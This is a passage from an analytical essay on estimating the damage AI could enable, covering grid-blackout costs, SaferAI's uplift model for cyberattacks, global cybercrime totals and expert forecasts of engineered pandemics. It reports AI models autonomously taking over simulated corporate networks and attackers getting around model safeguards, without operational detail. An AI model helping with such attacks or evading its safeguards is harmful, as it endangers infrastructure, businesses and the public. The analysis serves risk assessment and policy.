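Some analysts start from hurricanes instead. To estimate the cost of a scenario in which an AI security system brings the country to a standstill, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) scales up the losses from Hurricanes Sandy and Maria to the whole United States. Those losses include the effects of closed ports and disrupted hospitals as well as power cuts. They also include flooded houses, which a cyberattack would not cause, and this makes the estimate too high. But New York could call on repair crews from other states after Sandy, and few would be available in a national emergency, which makes the estimate too low. These two errors may not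 cancel out.

One of the more dramatic assumptions in *Business Blackout* is that looting spreads until, by the second week, many people stay indoors after dark. Hurricanes can also be used to check this assumption, and Johansmeyer (2025), who does so in *Lights Out*, doubts that the risk is as great as feared.

Deaths are the largest omission. Business Blackout describes heat deaths in nursing homes, failed hospital generators and road accidents, but it neither counts the dead nor puts a value on them. Texas's health department attributed 246 deaths to the state's 2021 storm, in which more than ten million people were affected by power cuts. At the same rate, a blackout affecting ten times as many people would cause around 2,500 deaths, which at $13 million each would add $32 billion to GovAI's $100 billion. This is only a rough guide, because most of the Texas deaths were from the cold,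 and a summer blackout would kill in different ways and perhaps in different numbers. But a death toll of that size would meet OpenAI's threshold of thousands of people, even though the economic damage fell short of hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The case for a $10 billion threshold

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for costly precautions designed around that one scenario. Its researchers looked at two ways of causing a blackout that large and found that no single technical skill would hold an attacker back. The hard part is running the whole operation, which has to combine many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects a successful attack on the grid to take months of planning, significant resources and a team with a broad range of expertise, which makes hostile states the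 main threat.

GovAI draws two arguments from this. First, if an AI system could give a less skilled group enough help to cause a $100 billion blackout, it could probably help the same group do something worse in another field, so the grid would be the wrong place to look for the first sign of danger. Second, the most capable states may already be able to carry out the attack. Fear of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside active conflict, and it is unclear how much AI would add to the risk by making the attack easier.

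The first argument depends on a guess about which dangerous abilities will arrive first, and a model could turn out to be much better at hacking than at biology. The second is much weaker during a war, when a state may care less about retaliation.

GovAI suggests that attacks that cause $10 billion in damage are qualitatively easier and may make a more useful threshold. At $143 per person per day, $10 billion is equivalent to 70 million person-days without power, or ten million people losing power for a week. The total cost would be on the scale of the 2003 blackout's. Fear of retaliation also deters smaller attacks less. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes an attacker who wants to inflict billions of dollars in direct losses while staying below the level that would trigger "unequivocal retaliation".

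Even $10 billion in damage would require a long or very widespread outage. In one of that study's grid scenarios, about a million customers lose power. At two and a half people per customer and GovAI's rate of $143 per person per day, they would lose about $360 million a day, so the power would have to stay off for four weeks to reach $10 billion. Centrii, a company that assesses cyber risk for energy firms, estimates that an attack on the batteries that support the Texas grid would cause $12 billion to $65 billion in damage and affect up to 30 million people, as Batteries International reported. At GovAI's rate, that range corresponds to three to fifteen days without power for all 30 million. Centrii sells help with such risks, which is a reason to treat the upper figure with some care.

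GovAI's argument about coordination looks weaker since autumn 2026. Astra can carry out an attack without a person guiding each step, and in December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated corporate network without help. Someone with access to such a model could run a hundred copies at once, which would be far easier than recruiting a hundred skilled hackers, paying them and keeping them quiet.

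Still, taking over one simulated network with no active defenders is much easier than blacking out a third of the country. The attackers would have to stay hidden at many companies and then succeed at enough of them at the same time, and being discovered at one company could alert the rest. Equipment also varies from plant to plant, so Business Blackout predicts that any attack would work at only some of its targets. Utilities also have access to AI. According to S&P Global, US officials urged utility executives and AI developers in 2026 to discuss what the new models mean for both attacking and defending the energy sector.

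It is uncertain how well the grid would withstand a coordinated attack. *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that federal regulators had not evaluated a coordinated attack on scattered targets when they decided which companies must meet the full set of grid security standards. Attackers could therefore target several smaller companies at once, each exempt from the full standards.

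On balance, the new models strengthen the case for the lower threshold. A $10 billion attack needs fewer simultaneous successes, so AI that can attack one company at a time makes it possible sooner. OpenAI already tracks cyberattacks as a category, but a lower threshold could make the strictest safeguards begin at a lower level of ability, because a model may be able to help black out one state well before it can help black out fifteen.

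## Estimating how much AI adds to the risk of attack

A week-long blackout costs the same whether or not AI helped cause it. AI affects the expected loss by changing how many groups attempt an attack, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Risk analysts call the increase in expected loss "uplift" and measure it against a baseline, the level of harm without AI assistance.

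SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a method for estimating uplift in December 2025 in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

### Four factors

For each kind of attack, SaferAI multiplies four numbers:

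expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that each success does $5 million of damage. The 1,000 attempts produce 20 successes, which cost $100 million a year. Now suppose AI raises every factor by half:

| Factor | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
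| Groups | 50 | 75 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $506 million |

Each increase in the table is modest, but together they multiply the risk by just over five (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). SaferAI calls the rise in the number of attempts "volume uplift" (2.25 times here) and the rise in their chance of success "efficacy uplift" (1.5 times). It also looks for "target uplift", in which attackers move to larger or better-defended victims, but has no single formula for it.

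Errors multiply in the same way. An analyst who overestimates each factor by 50% will get a total five times too high. If the true value of each factor could be anywhere from half to double the estimate, the true total could be from $6 million to $1.6 billion. Some errors will cancel out, but an expert who is too impressed by AI will probably set all four factors too high.

The factors also influence one another. If AI doubled the chance of success and changed nothing else, the loss in the example would double to $200 million. But the higher chance of success might attract 25 more groups, which would raise the loss to $300 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not capture this link.

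Splitting the total is still useful because two analysts whose totals differ fivefold can see whether they disagree about the number of gangs or the damage each gang does.

### How SaferAI builds a model

The researchers first choose which attacks to model. They sort attackers, targets and types of attack into categories, which can be combined in more than 500 ways. They then drop combinations that are unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to gain much from AI. The nine that remain range from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state's hackers. Two are ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, and two others sabotage electricity companies.

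They then break each attack into stages, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and assume that the attacker must complete every one. The attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded. An attack with five stages and an 80% chance at each would succeed about 33% of the time. A single stage is easier to estimate than a whole attack, but experts may picture different ways of completing the stages, and the combined figure may then not correspond to any real attack.

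The next step is to estimate the baseline from crime statistics, past cases and specialists' advice. To check whether reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is reassuring, but they tested only one person.

SaferAI measures AI's ability with two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them. A controlled trial of attackers with and without AI would be better evidence, but it would be expensive and would only cover existing models. It would also be impossible to run with some attackers, because no government will lend its best hackers to an experiment.

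The researchers therefore ask experts to estimate what each factor would be if attackers had full access to a model of a given ability. The experts do this for several benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, each time assuming a model that can reliably solve that task and all easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies within that range. The group discusses the answers, and everyone then estimates again.

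Finally, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible totals.

### Ten gangs with 200 attempts each

SaferAI published its full baseline for one scenario, ransomware attacks on firms with about 75 to 250 employees. Its best guesses were:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

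The data behind this is thin because attackers rarely reveal their failures, and victims often hide attacks or never notice them. SaferAI's researchers arrived at ten gangs by first assuming that there were 700 ransomware gangs in total, based partly on the known size of one network. They then estimated what share were large enough, attacked firms of this size, both stole and locked data, and broke in by the method in the scenario. Published figures for the share that both steal and lock data ranged from about 30% to more than 90%, partly because the sources defined it differently. SaferAI used 40%. Using 96% would have given 22 gangs and more than doubled the total.

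SaferAI estimated the number of attempts a gang makes each year in three ways. It got about 150 based on the gang's staff, about 350 based on known successes, and about 400 based on the gang needing one paid ransom a month. It settled on 200, with a plausible range of 75 to 500. But the two higher results assume a success rate of about 10%. At the 6.4% that SaferAI uses elsewhere in the same model, they would be about 550 and 625, both above that range.

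The damage per successful attack consists of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 in ransom, averaged over all victims, including the many who don't pay. The recovery cost comes from a survey in which Sophos, a security company, asked firms about their most significant ransomware attack, so it is probably too high for a typical one.

These gangs' earnings per person are roughly consistent with total ransom payments. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person, they would collect about $600 million a year in ransoms. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. But ransoms are only a fifth of the damage in the model, so this check leaves most of the estimate untested.

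The ranges show why SaferAI runs a simulation. The loss would be about $29,000 a year if every input were at the bottom of its range and about $16 billion if every input were at the top. Either result would require 13 separate estimates to be wrong in the same direction. The simulation gives such combinations very little weight, which is reasonable as long as the errors don't have a common cause.

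### What human and simulated experts estimated

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate uplift, and nine took part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms, which alone required about 50 estimates from each expert in two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to simulate estimates from five invented specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

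The simulated experts also worked on the ransomware scenario, so the two panels can be compared. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. The human experts' estimates of the total uplift were sometimes more than ten times higher than the simulated experts'.

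The close match on probabilities is weaker evidence than it seems. A probability can't exceed 100%, so two panels that both start from a baseline of 70% have little room to disagree about an increase. The number of gangs has no such limit. Differences in quantities also compound. If one panel's figures for gangs, attempts and damage were each 70% below the other's, its total would be 97% lower.

Neither panel is known to be right, and both made odd mistakes. One human expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable model, even though it could do everything the weaker one could. Other evidence on simulated panels is mixed. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate them, cites a study in which simulated panels'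 ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's ratings.

In SaferAI's models, the AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the amateur's invoice fraud. It reduced the expected loss in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. According to the simulated experts, AI tools of the time might hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline ranges, with fewer very high values, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. Part of the apparent fall may therefore be an artifact of the method.

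SaferAI also modeled a "saturated" case, in which AI can solve even the hardest tasks it selected from the two benchmarks. This was hypothetical in October 2025. For ransomware against smaller firms, the simulated experts' estimates led to these yearly losses:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most common result | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
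| AI that saturates both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million can't be compared with the $102 million baseline, because the first is the most common result of a simulation and the second is a product of best guesses. SaferAI instead measures uplift by comparing averages.

Better AI roughly doubles the most common result, but the high estimate for October 2025 AI is about 200 times the low one. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as which stages of an attack AI helps with most. Even those comparisons rest mainly on estimates from simulated experts, because human experts estimated uplift in only one scenario.

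### What a benchmark score leaves out

Benchmark tasks are a poor proxy for crimes. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although SaferAI's largest uplift was for a fraud that depends on deception. The researchers used Cybench to estimate the chance that a victim pays a ransom because the benchmark includes tasks on encryption, but they concede that this is not ideal. Many of the human experts also found it hard to say what skill at coding implies about skill at negotiation.

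Converting a score into a level of ability loses more information. SaferAI ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, with help from AI. The best system it knew of had found the flaws in five of them, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. To place this system on its scale, SaferAI added up the ranks and treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The system had actually failed at 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones.

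The models also leave out most of what defenders might do in response. The researchers justify this by saying they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. But if defenders used AI to halve attackers' chance of success in the example with 75 groups, the loss would fall from $506 million to $253 million.

The risk that AI adds also depends on how much access attackers have to the model. SaferAI assumes that they can use its full capabilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by modifying a model they can download. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation but multiplies AI-enabled harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service, less than 1 if access is restricted, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download it. If restricting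 access cut the factor to 0.2, the $406 million that AI adds in the example would shrink to about $81 million. The paper's own values are illustrative, and its evidence is weakest on how much restrictions help.

### Why the method says little about catastrophes

SaferAI's method works best for crimes that already happen often. If nobody has attempted an attack before, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. The researchers give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium plant, where an analyst would have to estimate the number of attackers and attempts with no past cases to draw on. SaferAI says entirely new kinds of attack need a different approach.

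None of the nine scenarios comes close to causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At GovAI's daily rate, even the blackout affecting a million customers would have to last a year and a half to cost $200 billion.

The simulation also can't produce losses above a fixed maximum. SaferAI represents each quantity with a PERT distribution, a curve that has a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. Its average is:

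average = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6

Suppose a ransomware attack costs at least $0.3 million, most likely $0.8 million and at most $2 million. The average is $0.9 million, and no simulated attack can cost more than $2 million. If one attack in a thousand cost $1 billion, that should add about $1 million to the average, but raising the maximum to $1 billion makes the formula give an average of $167 million. This type of curve can't combine a modest typical loss with a very small chance of an enormous one.

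Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate total damage when losses have a heavy tail, and they recommend modeling extreme losses separately. Experts could in principle allow for rare disasters when they estimate the average damage, since the range they give is meant to express their uncertainty about that average, but Murray and colleagues doubt that this is enough.

Many small attacks and a tiny chance of a huge one can have the same expected loss, so even an accurate total would not be a forecast of catastrophe. SaferAI's researchers recognize that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

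### How far AI has moved since October 2025

SaferAI's benchmark scores are now far out of date. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it was tested on, and the best published BountyBench score for finding flaws was 12.5%. Newer evidence comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks where testers can measure a whole attack instead of separate tasks.

Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on a 32-step attack on a corporate network in a cyber range, and reported that models were making progress. Anterola and colleagues call this test the best public proxy for the ability to carry out a long attack unaided, but warn that it does not directly measure how often real crimes succeed.

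In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated corporate network. These models are probably closer to SaferAI's saturated case than to the AI of October 2025, but this is a judgment, because there is no direct way to convert success on a simulated network into a Cybench or BountyBench score.

The number of attempts per attacker may need the most revision. SaferAI assumed that an attempt takes a gang about five days of skilled work, so it put the practical limit at about 150 a year. If an AI system could make an attempt for a hypothetical $200, a thousand attempts would cost $200,000, which a gang with $1 million could easily afford. The simulated experts never made the number of attempts the main cause of added risk, because more attempts also require more infrastructure and create more chances of being caught. Those limits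 still apply, but skilled labor may no longer be a constraint, at least for criminals who can get an equally capable model without safeguards.

Success on a cyber range may suggest a higher chance of success against real networks, but it doesn't show how many more people would turn to crime or how much damage each attack would do.

### Broad bands and testable predictions

Some researchers avoid precise totals. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts reached no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. It explains that probabilistic risk assessment, the standard approach in nuclear power, assumes that engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system could fail. That is much harder for AI systems that people can use for almost anything.

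Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted the approach to AI. Assessors work through a system's abilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the areas of life it could affect. They trace possible paths forward from an ability to a harm, and backward from a harm to the abilities it would require. To estimate likelihood, they multiply three probabilities:

chance of harm = chance the ability exists × chance someone misuses it, if it exists × chance of harm, if misused

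They then place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, each of which can span a factor of ten or more, and record their assumptions. Jackson and colleagues, including Wisakanto, call this method "robust and defensible".

Broad bands fit the evidence better than a precise figure such as $102 million, because SaferAI's own results span a factor of 100 or more. But bands can hide important changes, such as AI doubling a yearly loss from $200 million to $400 million. Someone also still has to use judgment to estimate the three probabilities.

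A precise prediction is useful because it can be clearly wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, its makers have to revise it, whereas almost any outcome could fit a prediction of "significant" harm. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before controlled uplift trials and then compare them with the results. One of their ransomware models predicts that, once AI saturates BountyBench, attacks per gang will rise enough for security companies to notice.

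A rise in attacks would not prove the model right, because attackers' tools, defenses and policing all change at the same time, making it hard to tell how much of any increase is due to AI. Researchers would also need consistent figures for cybercrime each year.

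## Estimating the yearly cost of cybercrime and AI's share of it

Cybercrime can cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year without any single catastrophe. If AI helped criminals around the world defraud slightly more people, or take slightly more from each, the extra losses could match the cost of a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people. To judge that possibility, an analyst needs to know how much cybercrime costs now and how much AI adds. Published estimates of the current cost differ by a factor of about a thousand.

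*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), the GovAI report behind the $500 billion figure mentioned earlier, reviews 27 estimates that range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Only seven are totals that the original sources published. The researchers calculated the other 20 by scaling up narrower data, such as complaints to the police, surveys of victims and payments into criminals' cryptocurrency accounts. The estimates differ partly because some sources cover only fraud against individuals and others only attacks on companies, and partly because the sources' methods raise or lower the totals.

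### How GovAI reaches $500 billion

GovAI adds up three estimates, for businesses, individuals and spending on defense. The first starts with a UK government survey of 2,180 firms. Of these, 43% reported a breach or attack in the past year. Among those, 16% suffered real harm, such as stolen money or lost access to files, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Spread over all firms, including the great majority that lost nothing, this comes to about $726 each. The researchers then scale it up:

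$726 × 3 × 1.43 million firms × 1.8 × 32 = about $180 billion

The factor of 1.8 adds the public sector, and the 32 scales the British total to the world, assuming that losses rise in line with the size of an economy. The 3 is GovAI's guess at how much to add for each firm's other incidents, because the survey's cost figure covers only the worst one. If the others added nothing, the total would be $60 billion. GovAI estimates that the average firm with a breach faced about 20 attacks a year, and if all of them were as bad as the worst, the total would be $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues think the truth is nearer the low end, because a firm's worst incident probably accounts for much of its yearly loss. They round the result to $200 billion.

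The estimate for individuals uses a 2020 survey in which Breen and colleagues asked roughly 10,000 American adults about six kinds of cybercrime. The average loss, again counting people who lost nothing, was $49.

$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million adults × 3.8 = about $207 billion

The 1.25 adjusts for inflation, and the 3.8 scales the US figure up to the world. Dividing by 0.30 accounts for crimes outside the survey, since the six it covered made up about 30% of cybercrime against individuals in older FBI complaint data.

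GovAI's table has two errors or inconsistencies here. It gives the result as $240 billion, which doesn't match the formula, and it lists the share as 14%, which is the figure for 2024. Investment and cryptocurrency scams, which the survey did not cover, have grown a lot since 2020. Dividing by 14% would raise individuals' losses to $444 billion and the total to nearly $750 billion.

Three market research firms estimate that worldwide spending on cybersecurity in 2024 was between $155 billion and $244 billion. GovAI uses a figure of $200 billion and assumes that half of it pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business estimate already includes. Adding the other $100 billion brings GovAI's estimate of the total yearly cost to about $500 billion, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

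As a partial check, GovAI also estimated the income of scam compounds, most of them in Southeast Asia, where gangs force some 370,000 to 500,000 people to defraud strangers online. Survivors describe monthly quotas of $25,000 to $50,000 per worker, which would bring in $111 billion to $300 billion a year. But gangs may use the quotas as threats, and few workers may meet them. An estimate based on the ransoms that gangs demand for releasing workers is $35 billion a year at most. The researchers' intuition is that the total is between $35 billion and $111 billion. That range is compatible with the estimate of $200 billion for all crimes against individuals but does little to confirm it.

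### How a few answers can decide a survey

Surveys reach victims who never went to the police, which is why GovAI prefers them. Their weakness is that a handful of answers can supply most of the total. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, show this with simple arithmetic. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people to estimate losses among 200 million. Each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds:

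$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

If that person really lost $5,000, the estimate is $9 billion too high. Mistakes in the other direction are much smaller, because a reported loss can't go below zero. Ninety victims who each lost $500 would have to forget to mention it to cancel out that one exaggeration.

In a 2006 survey of about 5,000 people on identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated total, more than tripling it. The commission's published estimates were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. Those swings are more likely to be noise than the result of a sudden, temporary drop in crime.

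The problem is worse for rare crimes. If 2% of the 1,000 respondents are victims, the estimate depends on 20 answers. If losses are as unequal as American wealth, about half of the total will come from one of those 20 people. For a crime that affects 1% of people, a survey in which 1% of respondents make things up could contain as many invented victims as real ones.

Small samples can also miss the largest losses. In the UK survey, fewer than 80 large firms gave cost figures. The survey counts any firm with at least 250 employees as large, and some have more than 100,000, so the average may depend on whether one of the biggest firms happened to take part.

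The same arithmetic applies to GovAI's estimate for individuals. Bank and credit card fraud accounts for $38 of the $49 average loss, and only about 1% of respondents, or roughly 110 people, lost money that way. With 10,000 respondents, a single claim of $50,000 raises the average by $5. After GovAI adjusts for inflation, other crimes and other countries, that $5 becomes $21 billion a year, so five such claims would add more than $100 billion.

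Florêncio and Herley conclude that the surveys they examined are not at all trustworthy, and advise readers to discard any estimate that gives no median or other measure of how concentrated the losses are. Their judgment is too harsh if the question is only whether cybercrime costs tens of billions, hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. A survey with a few bad answers may be wrong by $50 billion and still make $10 trillion look implausible.

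### Where the trillions come from

The highest figures in GovAI's review come from three 2018 models by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. The models gave $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two add up what companies could lose if attacks on everything exposed succeeded, without accounting for how often attacks happen. The second counts all assets as exposed, which RAND notes would include a cornfield. The third takes the share of revenue that firms lost in about 900 recorded incidents and applies it to whole industries, although the incidents that get recorded are usually the expensive ones. Its result would be about 22% of world output. Lukosiute and colleagues read all three figures as theoretical maximums and point out that RAND did not set out to measure actual losses.

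Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing company, also gives figures in the trillions. Its editor-at-large, Braue (2025), in *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031*, put the cost at $10.5 trillion for 2025. The 2031 figure in the title is the 2025 figure with 2.5% growth a year:

$10.5 trillion × 1.025⁶ = $12.2 trillion

The copy of the release in the Journal of Cyber Policy attributes the growth rate to the company's belief that cybercrime has become too large to keep growing quickly. A reply to *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, traces the trillion-dollar estimates to a 2022 report by Cybersecurity Ventures and eSentire, a security company. That report predicted $8 trillion for 2023 without specifying the costs included. Reaching $10.5 trillion two years later requires growth of nearly 15% a year. Readers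 can therefore work out the growth rates but not how the original $8 trillion was calculated, and Lukosiute and colleagues list eSentire's total among those with no published method.

Cybersecurity Ventures also defines the cost broadly, counting lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and damage to reputation as well as stolen money and destroyed data. Nobody receives the value of destroyed data, yet Braue calls the total "the greatest transfer of economic wealth in history".

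Security companies benefit from alarming totals, which is a reason to ask how the totals were calculated but doesn't prove them wrong. CSIS's *Net Losses*, an older estimate made with the security company McAfee, put the cost at more than $400 billion a year, close to GovAI's estimate.

### What victims report to the FBI

Police records, by contrast, understate the cost of cybercrime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $20.877 billion in losses, up 26% from 2024, from just over a million complaints. Fraud accounts for 85% of the losses, including $8.6 billion from investment scams. Most of the complaints come from Americans, and many victims never file one.

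The ransomware figure shows how much the FBI's data leave out. The FBI recorded only $32 million in losses from about 3,600 complaints, or about $9,000 each. That total excludes lost business, wages, equipment and outside repair work, and some victims report no amount. Chainalysis' count of ransoms paid worldwide in 2024, which excludes all other damage, was 25 times as high.

GovAI estimates worldwide losses by multiplying the losses reported to the FBI by 3.8 and dividing by the share of crimes that victims report. With the $16.6 billion reported for 2024, a 10% reporting rate gives $630 billion and a 90% rate gives $70 billion. The 10% rate comes from a former FBI official's remark about 2016 and probably makes the total too high, because victims with larger losses are more likely to report them.

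The Consumer Federation of America made a similar adjustment for the United States alone. It multiplied the FBI's 2025 loss figure by about seven, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). GovAI's estimates for individuals and businesses imply about $105 billion for the United States, which is fairly close to the Federation's $148 billion. The two estimates are not fully independent, though, because GovAI used FBI complaints to scale up its survey of individuals.

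For 2025 the FBI also began to tag complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of total losses. This is a poor measure of what AI adds. Many victims don't know that a caller's voice or a chat message came from a machine, so the tag misses some cases. The tag requires only a reference to AI, so it could also cover a fake investment in an AI company that a human sold by phone. And some scams that did use AI would have worked without it.

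Another way to look for AI's effect is to compare forecasts of the FBI's total under slow and rapid AI progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert expected reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. Many of the experts cited deepfakes, automated targeting and personalized messages.

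Even under the rapid forecast, losses would grow more slowly than they have in recent years. Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion. If they kept doubling every three years, they would pass $80 billion in 2031. The experts may expect defenses to improve, or they may have underestimated the trend.

The $24 billion gap between the two forecasts comes closer to an estimate of AI's contribution than the FBI's tag does, although criminals would use AI in the slow case too. The gap covers only losses reported to the FBI. It would be about $100 billion a year worldwide with GovAI's scaling, even if victims reported 90% of crimes.

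### What a 20% rise would add

GovAI's 20% rise, which would add $100 billion a year, is an illustration, because Lukosiute and colleagues leave the size of AI's effect to later research. The result also depends heavily on the starting total:

| Yearly cost before the rise | Added by a 20% rise | Rise needed to add $100 billion | Rise needed to add $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (low end) | $20 billion | 100% | 200% |
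| $500 billion (best estimate) | $100 billion | 20% | 40% |
| $1 trillion (high end) | $200 billion | 10% | 20% |

At the low end of GovAI's interval, the yearly cost of cybercrime would have to double to add $100 billion. At GovAI's best estimate, it would have to rise by 40% to add $200 billion, the minimum for OpenAI's threshold.

AI's help to defenders could offset some or all of the rise, but access to it is uneven. Surnow notes that only about 50 organizations had access to Anthropic's Mythos in its first two months, and later about 200, most of them large multinationals. She expects small and foreign firms to suffer the heaviest losses. Total damage could therefore stay flat while smaller victims lose much more than before.

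### Why nobody might notice

No existing source would reliably show an extra $100 billion a year in cybercrime damage. GovAI's interval is $900 billion wide. The FBI's total has grown by between 21% and 64% every year since 2020, so a 20% rise from AI could go unnoticed. If the share of victims who complain went from 10% to 12%, reported losses would also rise by 20%, with no increase in crime.

Surveys would struggle too, since five large answers can move GovAI's figure for individuals by as much as the rise itself.

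Lukosiute and colleagues therefore suggest watching for more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, criminals discussing AI tools on their forums, and changes in staffing at scam operations. A standing panel of experts would review the evidence for each major type of crime and judge whether AI had increased the damage by, say, 20%. This would be better than waiting for the totals to change. But the panel would have to guess whether a scam compound that replaced half its workers with chatbots was cutting costs or defrauding twice as many people.

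### Whether a yearly total can be a catastrophe

Most company policies, like the state laws in California and New York, concern single events. GovAI argues that this may be a blind spot, because a thousand $100 million frauds do as much financial damage as one $100 billion attack. Small crimes can also ruin their victims. In 2025, more than 12,000 people aged 60 or over told the FBI they had each lost over $100,000.

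Banks and police can act against fraud as it builds up, which is one argument for treating single events differently, but they can do so only if someone notices it. If a $100 billion rise can go undetected, they may respond late or not at all.

A stronger objection is that a yearly threshold would catch almost any useful technology. The person who asked the LessWrong question pointed out that if cybercrime costs more than $1 trillion a year, anything that makes criminals 1% more productive does over $10 billion of damage. By that logic, governments might have to ban ordinary software improvements. Even with GovAI's lower total, a 0.2% rise would add $1 billion, and a better translation program could plausibly cause that while doing far more good.

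Regulators may consider more than single events. The European Union's code of practice lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" among the risks that AI developers must assess, and GovAI thinks this could include many smaller attacks. However, the wording fits hacking better than fraud, such as romance scams or fake investments, and fraud makes up most of the losses that victims report to the FBI.

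Yearly totals are a reasonable basis for deciding how much to spend on preventing fraud and for requiring inexpensive safeguards in AI products, but a poor basis for holding back a model. A developer making that decision would need to know the model's own net effect, and current data can't even show whether AI as a whole has raised the total by a fifth.

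## Estimating the cost of mass death, from engineered pandemics to extinction

Deaths could make up most of the damage from an engineered pandemic, whereas fraud and blackouts mostly cause financial losses. An estimate of pandemic damage therefore depends on how likely the pandemic is, how many people it would kill and what value the analyst puts on a life. At $13 million per death, close to the value used in US transport policy, a pandemic that killed a million people would cause $13 trillion in damage, not counting business closures or hospital bills. At that value, about 15,400 deaths would amount to $200 billion.

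### How likely experts think a human-caused epidemic is

The largest survey on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. The institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that probability would change if AI reached certain levels of ability, with and without safeguards.

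| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under these safeguards, AI companies would stop users from getting around their models' restrictions, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts think these measures would cut the risk by about two-thirds, almost back to its original level.

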